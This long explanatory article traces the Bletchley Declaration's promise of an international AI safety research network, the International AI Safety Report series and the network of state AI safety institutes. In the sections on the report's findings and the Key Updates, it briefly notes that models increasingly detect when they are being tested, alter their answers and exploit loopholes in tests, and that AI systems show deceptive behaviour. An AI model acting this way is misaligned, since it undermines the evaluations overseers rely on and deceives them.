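# The Bletchley Declaration's promise of an international network of research on frontier AI safety

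## What did the countries at Bletchley Park promise?

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. Near the end, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Governments have since set up a series of expert reports on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a network of state institutes that test AI models. Whether either is the network in the Declaration depends on what the quoted sentence promised, which is not obvious.

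The UK government, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Officials planned for around 100 participants, according to the government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended, including ministers, heads of government, company executives, academics and people from civil society. The government's list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Ada Lovelace Institute and seven multilateral bodies, among them the United Nations. Two of the government's five objectives were to establish a "forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI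 safety and to identify areas for possible joint research.

### Frontier AI and the first safety institute

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, able to do many kinds of task, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow systems, which do a single kind of task, where these could cause harm. In 2023 the term covered mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to a UK government discussion paper for the summit. The definition sets no threshold of size or computing power, and because it refers to "today's" models, the standard changes as models improve. British officials evidently intended this, since their summit summary describes a frontier that keeps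 shifting.

The governments worried mainly that people might misuse such models, for instance in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, or that the models might escape their operators' control. The Declaration describes the possible harm as "serious, even catastrophic", which was strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted.

At the summit the UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government-backed technical organisation that tests advanced AI models and researches how to make them safe. It was the first of its kind, and several other governments have since copied it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic research on safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and academics. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how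 it behaves. The institute's staff might check whether a model helps an attacker write malicious code, whether its safeguards withstand attempts to break them, or whether it can deceive its operators.

The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify systems as safe or decide whether companies can release models, and in 2023 it relied on companies' pledges for access to those models. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with an initial £100 million. Ministers said they would maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. The United States announced its own institute in the same week. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that the American institute would write technical guidance to support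 federal rule-making, while the British one would work at the research frontier and share what it learned. The British institute, which calls itself AISI, still does this work, and in spring 2026 it published its tests of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Most of the Declaration concerns the benefits and risks of AI in general. The countries set a two-point agenda for frontier AI only towards the end. First, they would identify risks of shared concern and build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, keeping it up to date as the technology advances. Second, each country would build its own risk-based policies, including tools for safety testing and research capacity inside government, collaborating with the others "as appropriate" and allowing for different national laws. The network clause comes next and begins "In furtherance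 of this agenda", so the network is meant to serve both points. An international report on the science fits the first point, and state testing institutes fit the second because each government sets up its own.

"Resolve to support" is a weak commitment. A government could support a network without founding, funding or joining it, for example by nominating an expert or welcoming the network in a communiqué. "Resolve" expresses an intention, and the countries used the same verb for their general wish to work together and keep talking. The declaration never uses "shall", the word that usually marks a treaty obligation.

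"Internationally inclusive" means more. The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Chile, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). Some commentators counted 29 by including the EU. New Zealand was on the list of confirmed governments on 31 October but had no representative at the summit, according to *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), a report by RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

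The countries also resolved to extend their cooperation on frontier risks to more states, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. A research network of only a few rich allies would be hard to reconcile with those aims. But the clause contains no measure of inclusiveness, and the hosts were ambivalent about being inclusive. Fortune (2023) reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke favorably of China's attendance but added that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries.

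The network is then to be one that "encompasses and complements" collaboration both existing and new, whether multilateral, bilateral or plurilateral (among a limited group of states), and to work partly through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". That last phrase occurs four times in the Declaration. Its drafters were anxious not to tread on anyone's toes, and there were many toes. In the chair's summary, the UK government recorded that ministers saw the planned report on the science of frontier AI as a possible complement to three efforts in particular:

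- the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts preparing recommendations on how the world should govern AI;
- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries with an expert group on AI futures and an observatory of AI policy;
- the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative for applied research and practical projects.

Elsewhere, the summary mentions the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but in connection with company conduct more than research. Two days before the summit, this group of large democracies had published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The summit's participants expected these to set a baseline for developers. Still, when British officials explained the network to the press, they listed the G7 among the efforts it would complement.

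The network's stated purpose is to help provide "the best science available for policy making and the public good". So the network would supply evidence, and governments would continue to make the rules. The phrase doesn't specify whether the science has to be new, so either a careful summary of published research or an experiment would count.

The clause has no list of members, procedure for joining, secretariat, budget or deadline. The only date the countries looked ahead to was another meeting in 2024. The clause also has no legal force. The Declaration's published text ends with a list of the countries represented, although ministers and journalists said that governments had "signed" it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries agreed the following day to support an expert report on the state of the science.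 Unlike the network, that report had a named chair from the start.

### A new body or a loose label?

The countries may have promised to build an international research organisation, or at least a standing network with members and a programme of work. They may instead have used "network" as a convenient label for whatever research cooperation they and others were doing or might later do.

Some of the wording suggests that the countries meant a new body. They resolved to support "a" network, in the singular, and the word "complements" implies that it would be distinct from existing efforts, since a network made up only of those efforts could not complement them. Proposals at the time also included a joint project that would give leading safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. At the summit, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI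 organisation under the United Nations, as Frank recounts in the CSIS debrief.

But Lee's proposal is not in the Declaration. A month earlier, on 3 October, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had written that the event was not about setting up a new international institution, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. The UK proposed something more modest that month, a panel of academics who would summarise existing research every year. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) of Bloomberg, who saw the draft communiqué and its accompanying papers, reported the proposal in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*.

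The word "encompasses" is the best evidence that "network" was a loose label. An umbrella term can encompass the OECD and the UN's advisers, but an organisation founded in 2023 could hardly do so, though it could work alongside them. The countries also wrote of a network "of scientific research", without mentioning institutes or member states. British officials read the word loosely too in their paper on the new institute, which described the summit countries' "continued cooperation as an informal network" and presented the State of the Science report as part of that cooperation. The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), mentions the network but ties it to the UK's own institute and to existing international work. The word is absent from the chair's summary of 2 November and from the minister's report to Parliament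 a week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which includes the State of the Science report, the testing of models and the institute among the summit's results. The government would surely have told Parliament if it thought it had just won agreement to a new international body.

"Network" is therefore better read as a loose label, but the countries must have meant more than what was already going on, since they wrote of "new" collaboration. They must at least have meant that some further joint research would happen, that it would be open to a wide range of countries, and that policymakers would benefit from it. Such a promise is very hard to break, because almost any cooperation on AI safety research counts towards it. Even the network of safety institutes counts, though it rests on a separate agreement among ten countries and the EU, the *Seoul Statement of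 Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The word "inclusive" is the only part of the promise that gives critics much to hold a government to.

### What observers made of it

None of the experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* singled out the network. They judged the Declaration as a whole, and many complained that it stated aims without detailed or binding plans. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, saw principles for cooperation but no roadmap. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found it "heavy on vision, but, unsurprisingly, light on detail", and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey regretted that none of it was binding. Michael Huth of Imperial College London considered it important "as an expression of intent", and its wording doesn't support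 a much stronger claim.

Two objections in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) bear more directly on the network clause. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the general agreement that AI safety needed more research was a step in the wrong direction. Mittelstadt argued that researchers had spent a decade studying the harms of existing systems and working out remedies, and that a summit about the frontier in effect ignored that work. The worry is fair, since the countries promised research without promising to act on it, but it applies less to the newest models, whose abilities even their developers could not reliably predict. Mari Sako of Oxford's business school noticed that scientific and professional associations, which set many of the field's informal norms, had no explicit part in the proceedings. Their omission was odd given that the countries were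 promising a network of scientific research.

Admirers of the Declaration mostly praised the range of countries that had agreed to it. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought its value might be "largely symbolic" but called China's presence perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. Elena Simperl of King's College London was encouraged that the text had global reach and built on the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the governments at the summit would not have accepted the text had it contained any meaningful detail on how to regulate AI. A clause that gave the research network a budget and a membership list would probably also have had fewer than 28 countries behind it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge found the consensus "tremendously heartening".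 On the day the Declaration was released, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that the test would be whether the countries cooperated on concrete steps afterwards.

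## How did the promise lead to the International AI Safety Report?

On 2 November 2023, a day after agreeing the Declaration, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In its announcement, the UK government linked the report to the Declaration's aim of a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, but did not mention the research network, which the countries had promised a few lines later in the Declaration. The report therefore carries out a different sentence of the Declaration from the network clause, though nearly the same governments backed both, for much the same purpose.

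A group of experts would write a report summarising the best existing research and pointing out where more was needed, without doing new research or recommending policies. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work and supplied the secretariat. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Governments would nominate an Expert Advisory Panel to advise him. Officials wanted the report out before the next summit, which left about six months.

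The statement lists the EU and 29 countries, made up of the 28 that agreed the Declaration plus Mexico. New Zealand later nominated a panel member too, so the report had nominees from 30 countries.

That single report has become a series. Bengio's team called it the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024 and renamed it the International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

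### Who has the last word

In February 2024 officials set out the rules for the first report in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio got most of the power:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat can suggest writers but can't impose them.
2. The writers draft the text from existing literature. They may cite work that has not gone through peer review, because the field moves quickly, but they have to explain where experts disagree and where the evidence is limited.
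3. The panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts, and the chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus.
4. If they fail, the chair decides what the text will be.
5. Panel members see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have a footnote or a note in an appendix.

The obvious comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists in the room. The scientists can refuse a change that would make the text wrong, but they can't make delegates keep a sentence. In Berlin in 2014, a draft summary included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Delegates removed them because some governments feared that negotiators would use the charts against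 them.

This slow and sometimes bruising process gives governments a text that none of them can easily dispute later. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the general problem that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as cases where balancing these needs helped to spur collective action.

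Bengio's arrangement favours the scientists, because no delegate can strike out a finding and the writers can finish in months, whereas an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. But no government has agreed to the text. The report has a disclaimer at the front that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it. This still looks like the better approach for AI, because thirty governments negotiating each line about the abilities of current models would probably finish after those models had gone out of use.

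### The interim edition

In May 2024, shortly before the second summit was held in Seoul, the UK published the interim edition, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). Its 75 contributors included nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The report covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out some narrow systems that the Declaration had counted as frontier AI.

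The report found that developers understood little about how their own models worked. Testers could try a model on many inputs, but these spot checks often missed hazards, and companies often gave outside auditors too little access to do better. No existing technique offered strong assurance against harm. Developers were also increasing the computing power used to train leading models about fourfold a year. The report projected that if this growth continued, by the end of 2026 some models would take 40 to 100 times as much computing power to train as the largest published in 2023.

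The contributors disagreed openly about how fast AI would advance. Some thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Their forecasts depended mainly on whether they thought developers could fix problems such as unreliability with more data, more computing power and refinements to known methods, or would need new breakthroughs. They also disagreed about whether future systems might cause "loss of control", in which people can no longer constrain an AI system even when it is plainly doing harm, and about how hard this would be to prevent. They broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 could not cause it.

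The report's appendix of dissent contains two notes, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In one, Seoighe called the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, Seoighe asked for more on society, including education, democratic processes and ways to regulate, and called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither the American nor the Chinese nominee recorded an objection. Perhaps the writers had already dealt with their comments. The writers also repeatedly noted that experts disagree, which made the text harder to dissent from.

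The writers mostly kept to the rule against policy advice, but they made a mild recommendation in the conclusion. They invoked the precautionary principle to argue that reaching agreement was urgent and that the risks deserved resources for both research and remedies.

Bengio had taken no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. In a closing note, he acknowledged that this was a drawback, because companies had driven most of the recent advances and also did research on the risks. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

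### What changed by 2026

The full first edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit that February. By then the OECD also had a nominee. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, before the summit in India, with guidance from over 100 experts.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It justifies this partly by quoting the Declaration on the particular dangers at the frontier. The narrower scope fits the Declaration's frontier agenda, but it moves further from what Seoighe had asked for. People who complained at Bletchley that the focus on the frontier was drawing attention away from the known harms of existing systems now have more reason to complain.

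Bengio's team also added forecasts. The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to an acceleration in progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped produce more specific predictions. This is a sensible response to the disagreement among experts in the interim edition, because policymakers can do more with four scenarios than with a report of that disagreement.

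Companies now comment on drafts about the risks of their own products, which Bengio had ruled out two years earlier. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies comment on a consolidated version. The 18 industry reviewers for 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers still decide which comments to accept. Much of the evidence comes from these companies' own tests, so it would be hard to exclude them entirely.

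The findings changed too, most of all on weapons and hacking:

| Topic | Interim edition, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude that new models might help novices |
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Criminals and state-associated attackers use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software |
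| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities | They still do, but they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously |
| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, possibly completely | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing |
| Safety testing | Tests often miss hazards | Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them |

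The change on biological weapons is smaller than it looks. A developer that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, and the International AI Safety Report adds that nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. But the 2024 edition reviewed a handful of studies that found no clear effect, while the 2026 edition could cite companies that took the possibility seriously enough to change how they released their products.

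The finding about testing matters more for the Bletchley agenda because the Declaration's plan for frontier AI relies heavily on governments' ability to test models. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of safety, whoever runs the test.

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. He did not expect the India summit to produce treaties.

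### The United States drops out

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, says in its abstract that 29 nations nominated panel members, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. Earlier lists had 30 nations, including the United States, which is missing from the 2026 count.

The United States withdrew from the International AI Safety Report late in the process. In July 2025, the panel list in the UK government's notice about the report still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The American government may have disliked the content, or it may have had no particular objection to it, since it was leaving other international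 arrangements at the time, including the World Health Organization.

The American departure did the Report little scientific harm. The writing group still includes people from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, the big American developers reviewed the draft, and China's government still has a nominee. The political damage was greater, because the country that is home to most of the leading AI companies no longer backs the shared account of what their products can do. At the IPCC, an American delegation that disliked a summary could have held up its approval. The Report's rules let a government withdraw its backing but not block publication, so Bengio was able to publish without the United States.

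### Can a yearly report keep up?

According to the 2024 interim edition, the best models could "write short computer programs". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

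These numbers measure slightly different things. METR reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is a lower standard than completing it reliably, so part of the jump comes from the difference in measurement. But METR also found that its figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. If that pace held throughout, its account of coding ability was too low by roughly a factor of ten before the next annual edition could appear.

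In October 2025, Bengio's team began publishing short "Key Updates" between editions of the report because the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to the press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025). The first update covered capabilities and risks. It warned that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and alter their answers, as the same press release reported. The second update, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was published on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. Its examples included three leading developers that had recently applied enhanced safeguards.

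Publishing two updates in six weeks answers the objection well, but there seem to have been no more. In June 2026 the Australian government's page for the *Second key update* (2025) still described it as the second of two, and no third update or new edition appears to have come out by early December. The team designed the updates to keep up with fast progress but, as far as anyone can tell, published none during the ten months when they would have helped most.

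A minister who wants to know what the latest models can do will need a newer source by the summer after each edition of the Report. The Report's findings about method have lasted better. The doubts the interim edition raised about safety tests have only grown stronger, and a government that accepted them in 2024 would not have had to change its mind since.

### A permanent home, and a rival at the United Nations

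The rules of February 2024 covered only the first report, but called for the secretariat to explore ways of continuing after that year and, if possible, to announce a plan before the full edition. The series has continued under much the same arrangements. The UK government also commissioned the 2026 edition, and its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The Crown owns the copyright. Mila, the Quebec AI research institute with which Bengio is associated, has taken on a larger share of the work. The 2026 edition lists five Mila staff in the secretariat, up from one in the interim edition, alongside nine from the British institute.

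This has worked well enough for two editions, but it makes an international report depend heavily on one government's continued interest and one scientist's willingness to chair it. No treaty or international organisation requires anyone to produce a third edition.

The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could succeed the Report or compete with it. The panel first met in March 2026, a month after the Report's second edition came out. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. On 1 July they released the panel's *Preliminary Report*, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva the following week. The panel's members come from all five UN regions and cover seven areas, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the environment.

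Bengio presents the two efforts as complementary. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, he gave the UN panel as one reason for narrowing the Report to emerging risks, and most of what his team dropped falls within the panel's seven areas. But the two still overlap, because the UN panel also covers advances in AI science and security. Its members warn that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act, a problem close to the Report's "evidence dilemma". Bengio's comments in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) would fit either report. He pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not guarantee against catastrophic harm as capabilities increase.

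The UN panel differs from the Report in that it serves every member state, including the many that had no seat at Bletchley, and this affects its choice of questions. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes a short brief the panel published in November on how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for instance by adapting openly available models to local needs. The brief appeared the day before a special summit on AI safety that Barbados hosted with the UN. For a government with little computing power, it is probably more useful than another chapter on frontier risks, and it is closer to the Declaration's passages about developing countries than most of the Report is.

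The UN panel has had a harder first year because its independence has been questioned. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not make a finding wrong, but they give nearly 200 governments less reason to trust the panel's judgement about those companies.

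Merging Bengio's series with the UN panel's work would make the series permanent and open it to far more countries. Frontier safety would then have to compete with about six other subjects, and the writers would be closer to the kind of political bargaining that the 2024 rules kept out. For now, both continue under Bengio. The UN panel has the firmer timetable, and plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

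## How did the network of AI safety institutes come about, and who belongs to it?

The network of AI safety institutes began with fewer governments and a different document than Bengio's report did. On 2 November 2023, the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss how to test new models. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China had agreed to the Declaration but had no part in the agreement from this meeting.

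According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models built in their countries, both before and after release. They would work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They planned to develop common testing methods, exchange staff and, if they could do so safely, share results with countries where a company would deploy the model.

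The quoted phrase requires a partner to be politically close and technically able, two conditions that the Declaration's network clause does not set. The leaders started with friendly countries, but they also hoped to bring in more countries later and to help developing ones build testing capacity.

### Agreed in Seoul, launched in San Francisco

The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent at the leaders' session of the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. In the text, which the UK government published, they express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network "among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They suggest that institutes might share information about models, monitor harms, and build evaluations and data sets together. They cite the Bletchley testing statement by name, but not the Declaration.

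The network clause is also absent from the summit's two broader texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the same leaders promised to encourage cooperation by "nurturing networks" between institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), wrote of partnerships between institutes and tests that account for different languages and cultures. India and Kenya backed this text, but China and Brazil did not. The wider group of governments therefore supported cooperation between institutes, but only the smaller group agreed to form a network.

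The documents allow the Institutes' Network to be traced back through Seoul to the leaders' testing statement, but not to the Declaration's network clause. The leaders did describe the testing statement as building on the Declaration, and anyone presenting the Network as a product of Bletchley can cite that.

The network launched in November 2024. Some accounts date the launch to May 2024, but governments meeting in Seoul that month only agreed to launch it, as the title of the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* shows. On the day of the agreement, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the US institute would host a first meeting near San Francisco later that year. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she spoke of working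 with allies so that "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI.

Several institutes were already cooperating in pairs. The American institute had an agreement with the British one on testing methods, and another with the EU's AI Office to develop evaluation tools. Courtney Lang described these agreements for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and thought a wider forum could help settle basic terms. Governments did not agree, for example, on what "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) should mean for AI.

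The membership changed before the launch. In September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would join, as Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson report in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but take part only through the EU. That left nine countries and the EU as members. Their institutes and offices launched the Institutes' Network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

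In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the wider scientific community, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** working towards common practices, possibly through joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same model and compare their methods and results.
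- **Guidance:** developing shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

Each of the four includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can decline to share almost anything. The statement uses "inclusion" to mean outreach, and it has no procedure for countries to join.

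TIME reported from the meeting that the American institute was the first chair, but the network had little formal structure. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no secretariat and no formal rules for making decisions or admitting members. They thought it was better described as a gathering of separate organisations than as a single organisation. The British and American institutes did most of the organising, with help from other American agencies. Adan and her co-authors wanted a small secretariat, probably with permanent seats for those two institutes and rotating seats for others. Allen and Adamson at CSIS wanted the members who contributed most to have the most say, which would have produced much the same leadership.

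### Who is in and who is out

About a third of the 29 participants that agreed the Declaration belong to the Institutes' Network:

| Position | Number | Bletchley participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States |
| Take part only through the EU | 5 | Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Outside | 14 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates |

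New Zealand, which joined the Declaration later, is not in the network either. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or the Middle East. Before the launch, the organisers called the ten "initial" members, which suggested that more would join, but none seems to have done so. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which the British institute published in July after a meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten.

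The rule for membership is hard to infer from the list of members. A country evidently does not need an institute to join, since Kenya and Australia became members without having clearly said whether they would set one up. Having one is not enough either, because India announced its own in January 2025 and remains outside the network.

The members also differ in resources, structure and powers. According to CSIS, a typical institute in late 2024 had a budget of around $10 million a year, and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. The British institute had about £50 million a year. Singapore's institute is part of a university. The EU's AI Office, unlike the others, also enforces a law.

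### Should the group be small?

The main argument for a small group is trust. For example, few governments want to give the results of a hacking test to a rival, or to an ally with poor computer security. Adan and colleagues add that companies, which voluntarily let institutes test their models, may be less willing to do so if the results will circulate widely. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are also useful to anyone building a competing one.

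Allen and Adamson worry more about capacity. They warn that even countries with similar values may lack the expertise to contribute, and that admitting countries without it would make cooperation harder and the group less nimble.

Allen and Adamson nevertheless favoured letting more countries in, as did Adan and colleagues, who point out that no country is immune to the risks and that China and the United Arab Emirates both develop AI close to the frontier. If those countries test their models to different standards, or not at all, agreement among the ten is worth less. Allen and Adamson thought developing countries might notice risks that the members and their companies had missed. They suggested admitting countries that could show a minimum level of expertise and reaching the rest through bodies such as the OECD and the G20.

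Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership instead. Core members would vote and see everything the network shared. Associate members would join working groups and see some of it, and observers would help with particular projects. China could be an associate, or the members could invite individual Chinese institutions as observers and leave the government out. The British had treated China in much the same way at Bletchley.

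The argument from trust is weaker than it looks. Adan and colleagues themselves advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models or companies' sensitive technical data. They would share methods for testing national-security risks only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence, which would presumably exclude some of the ten members. That would leave the full membership mostly with general testing methods, on which it publishes its guidance. A country can help improve those published methods without being trusted with secrets.

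The argument from capacity is stronger, at least for countries with few specialists. It cannot justify leaving out China.

### China's absence and its own institute

On the day the San Francisco meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that many considered the first to rival OpenAI's best reasoning model. In a recorded speech to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, said that the Chinese Communist Party must not write the rules for AI.

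The reason for China's absence is still unclear. Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster, in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), note that China had agreed to the promise of an "internationally inclusive" network. They report several explanations that observers offered in private: Chinese officials may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Meinhardt and Webster think the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason, but Kenya and Australia joined without one, so it can hardly have been decisive. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the San Francisco meeting.

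China soon dealt with that obstacle. In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as the country's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It brings together eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

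*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Some of its member organisations test models for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals, but the association itself does not. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in English.

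CnAISDA has not brought China into the Institutes' Network, but Chinese organisations have had some contact with its members. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reports that the Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software.

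Such contacts are harder for Americans. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations. The listing doesn't forbid scientific conversation, but it makes people nervous about it. It is also somewhat unclear whom foreign testers should talk to. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and CnAISDA is one of many interested bodies.

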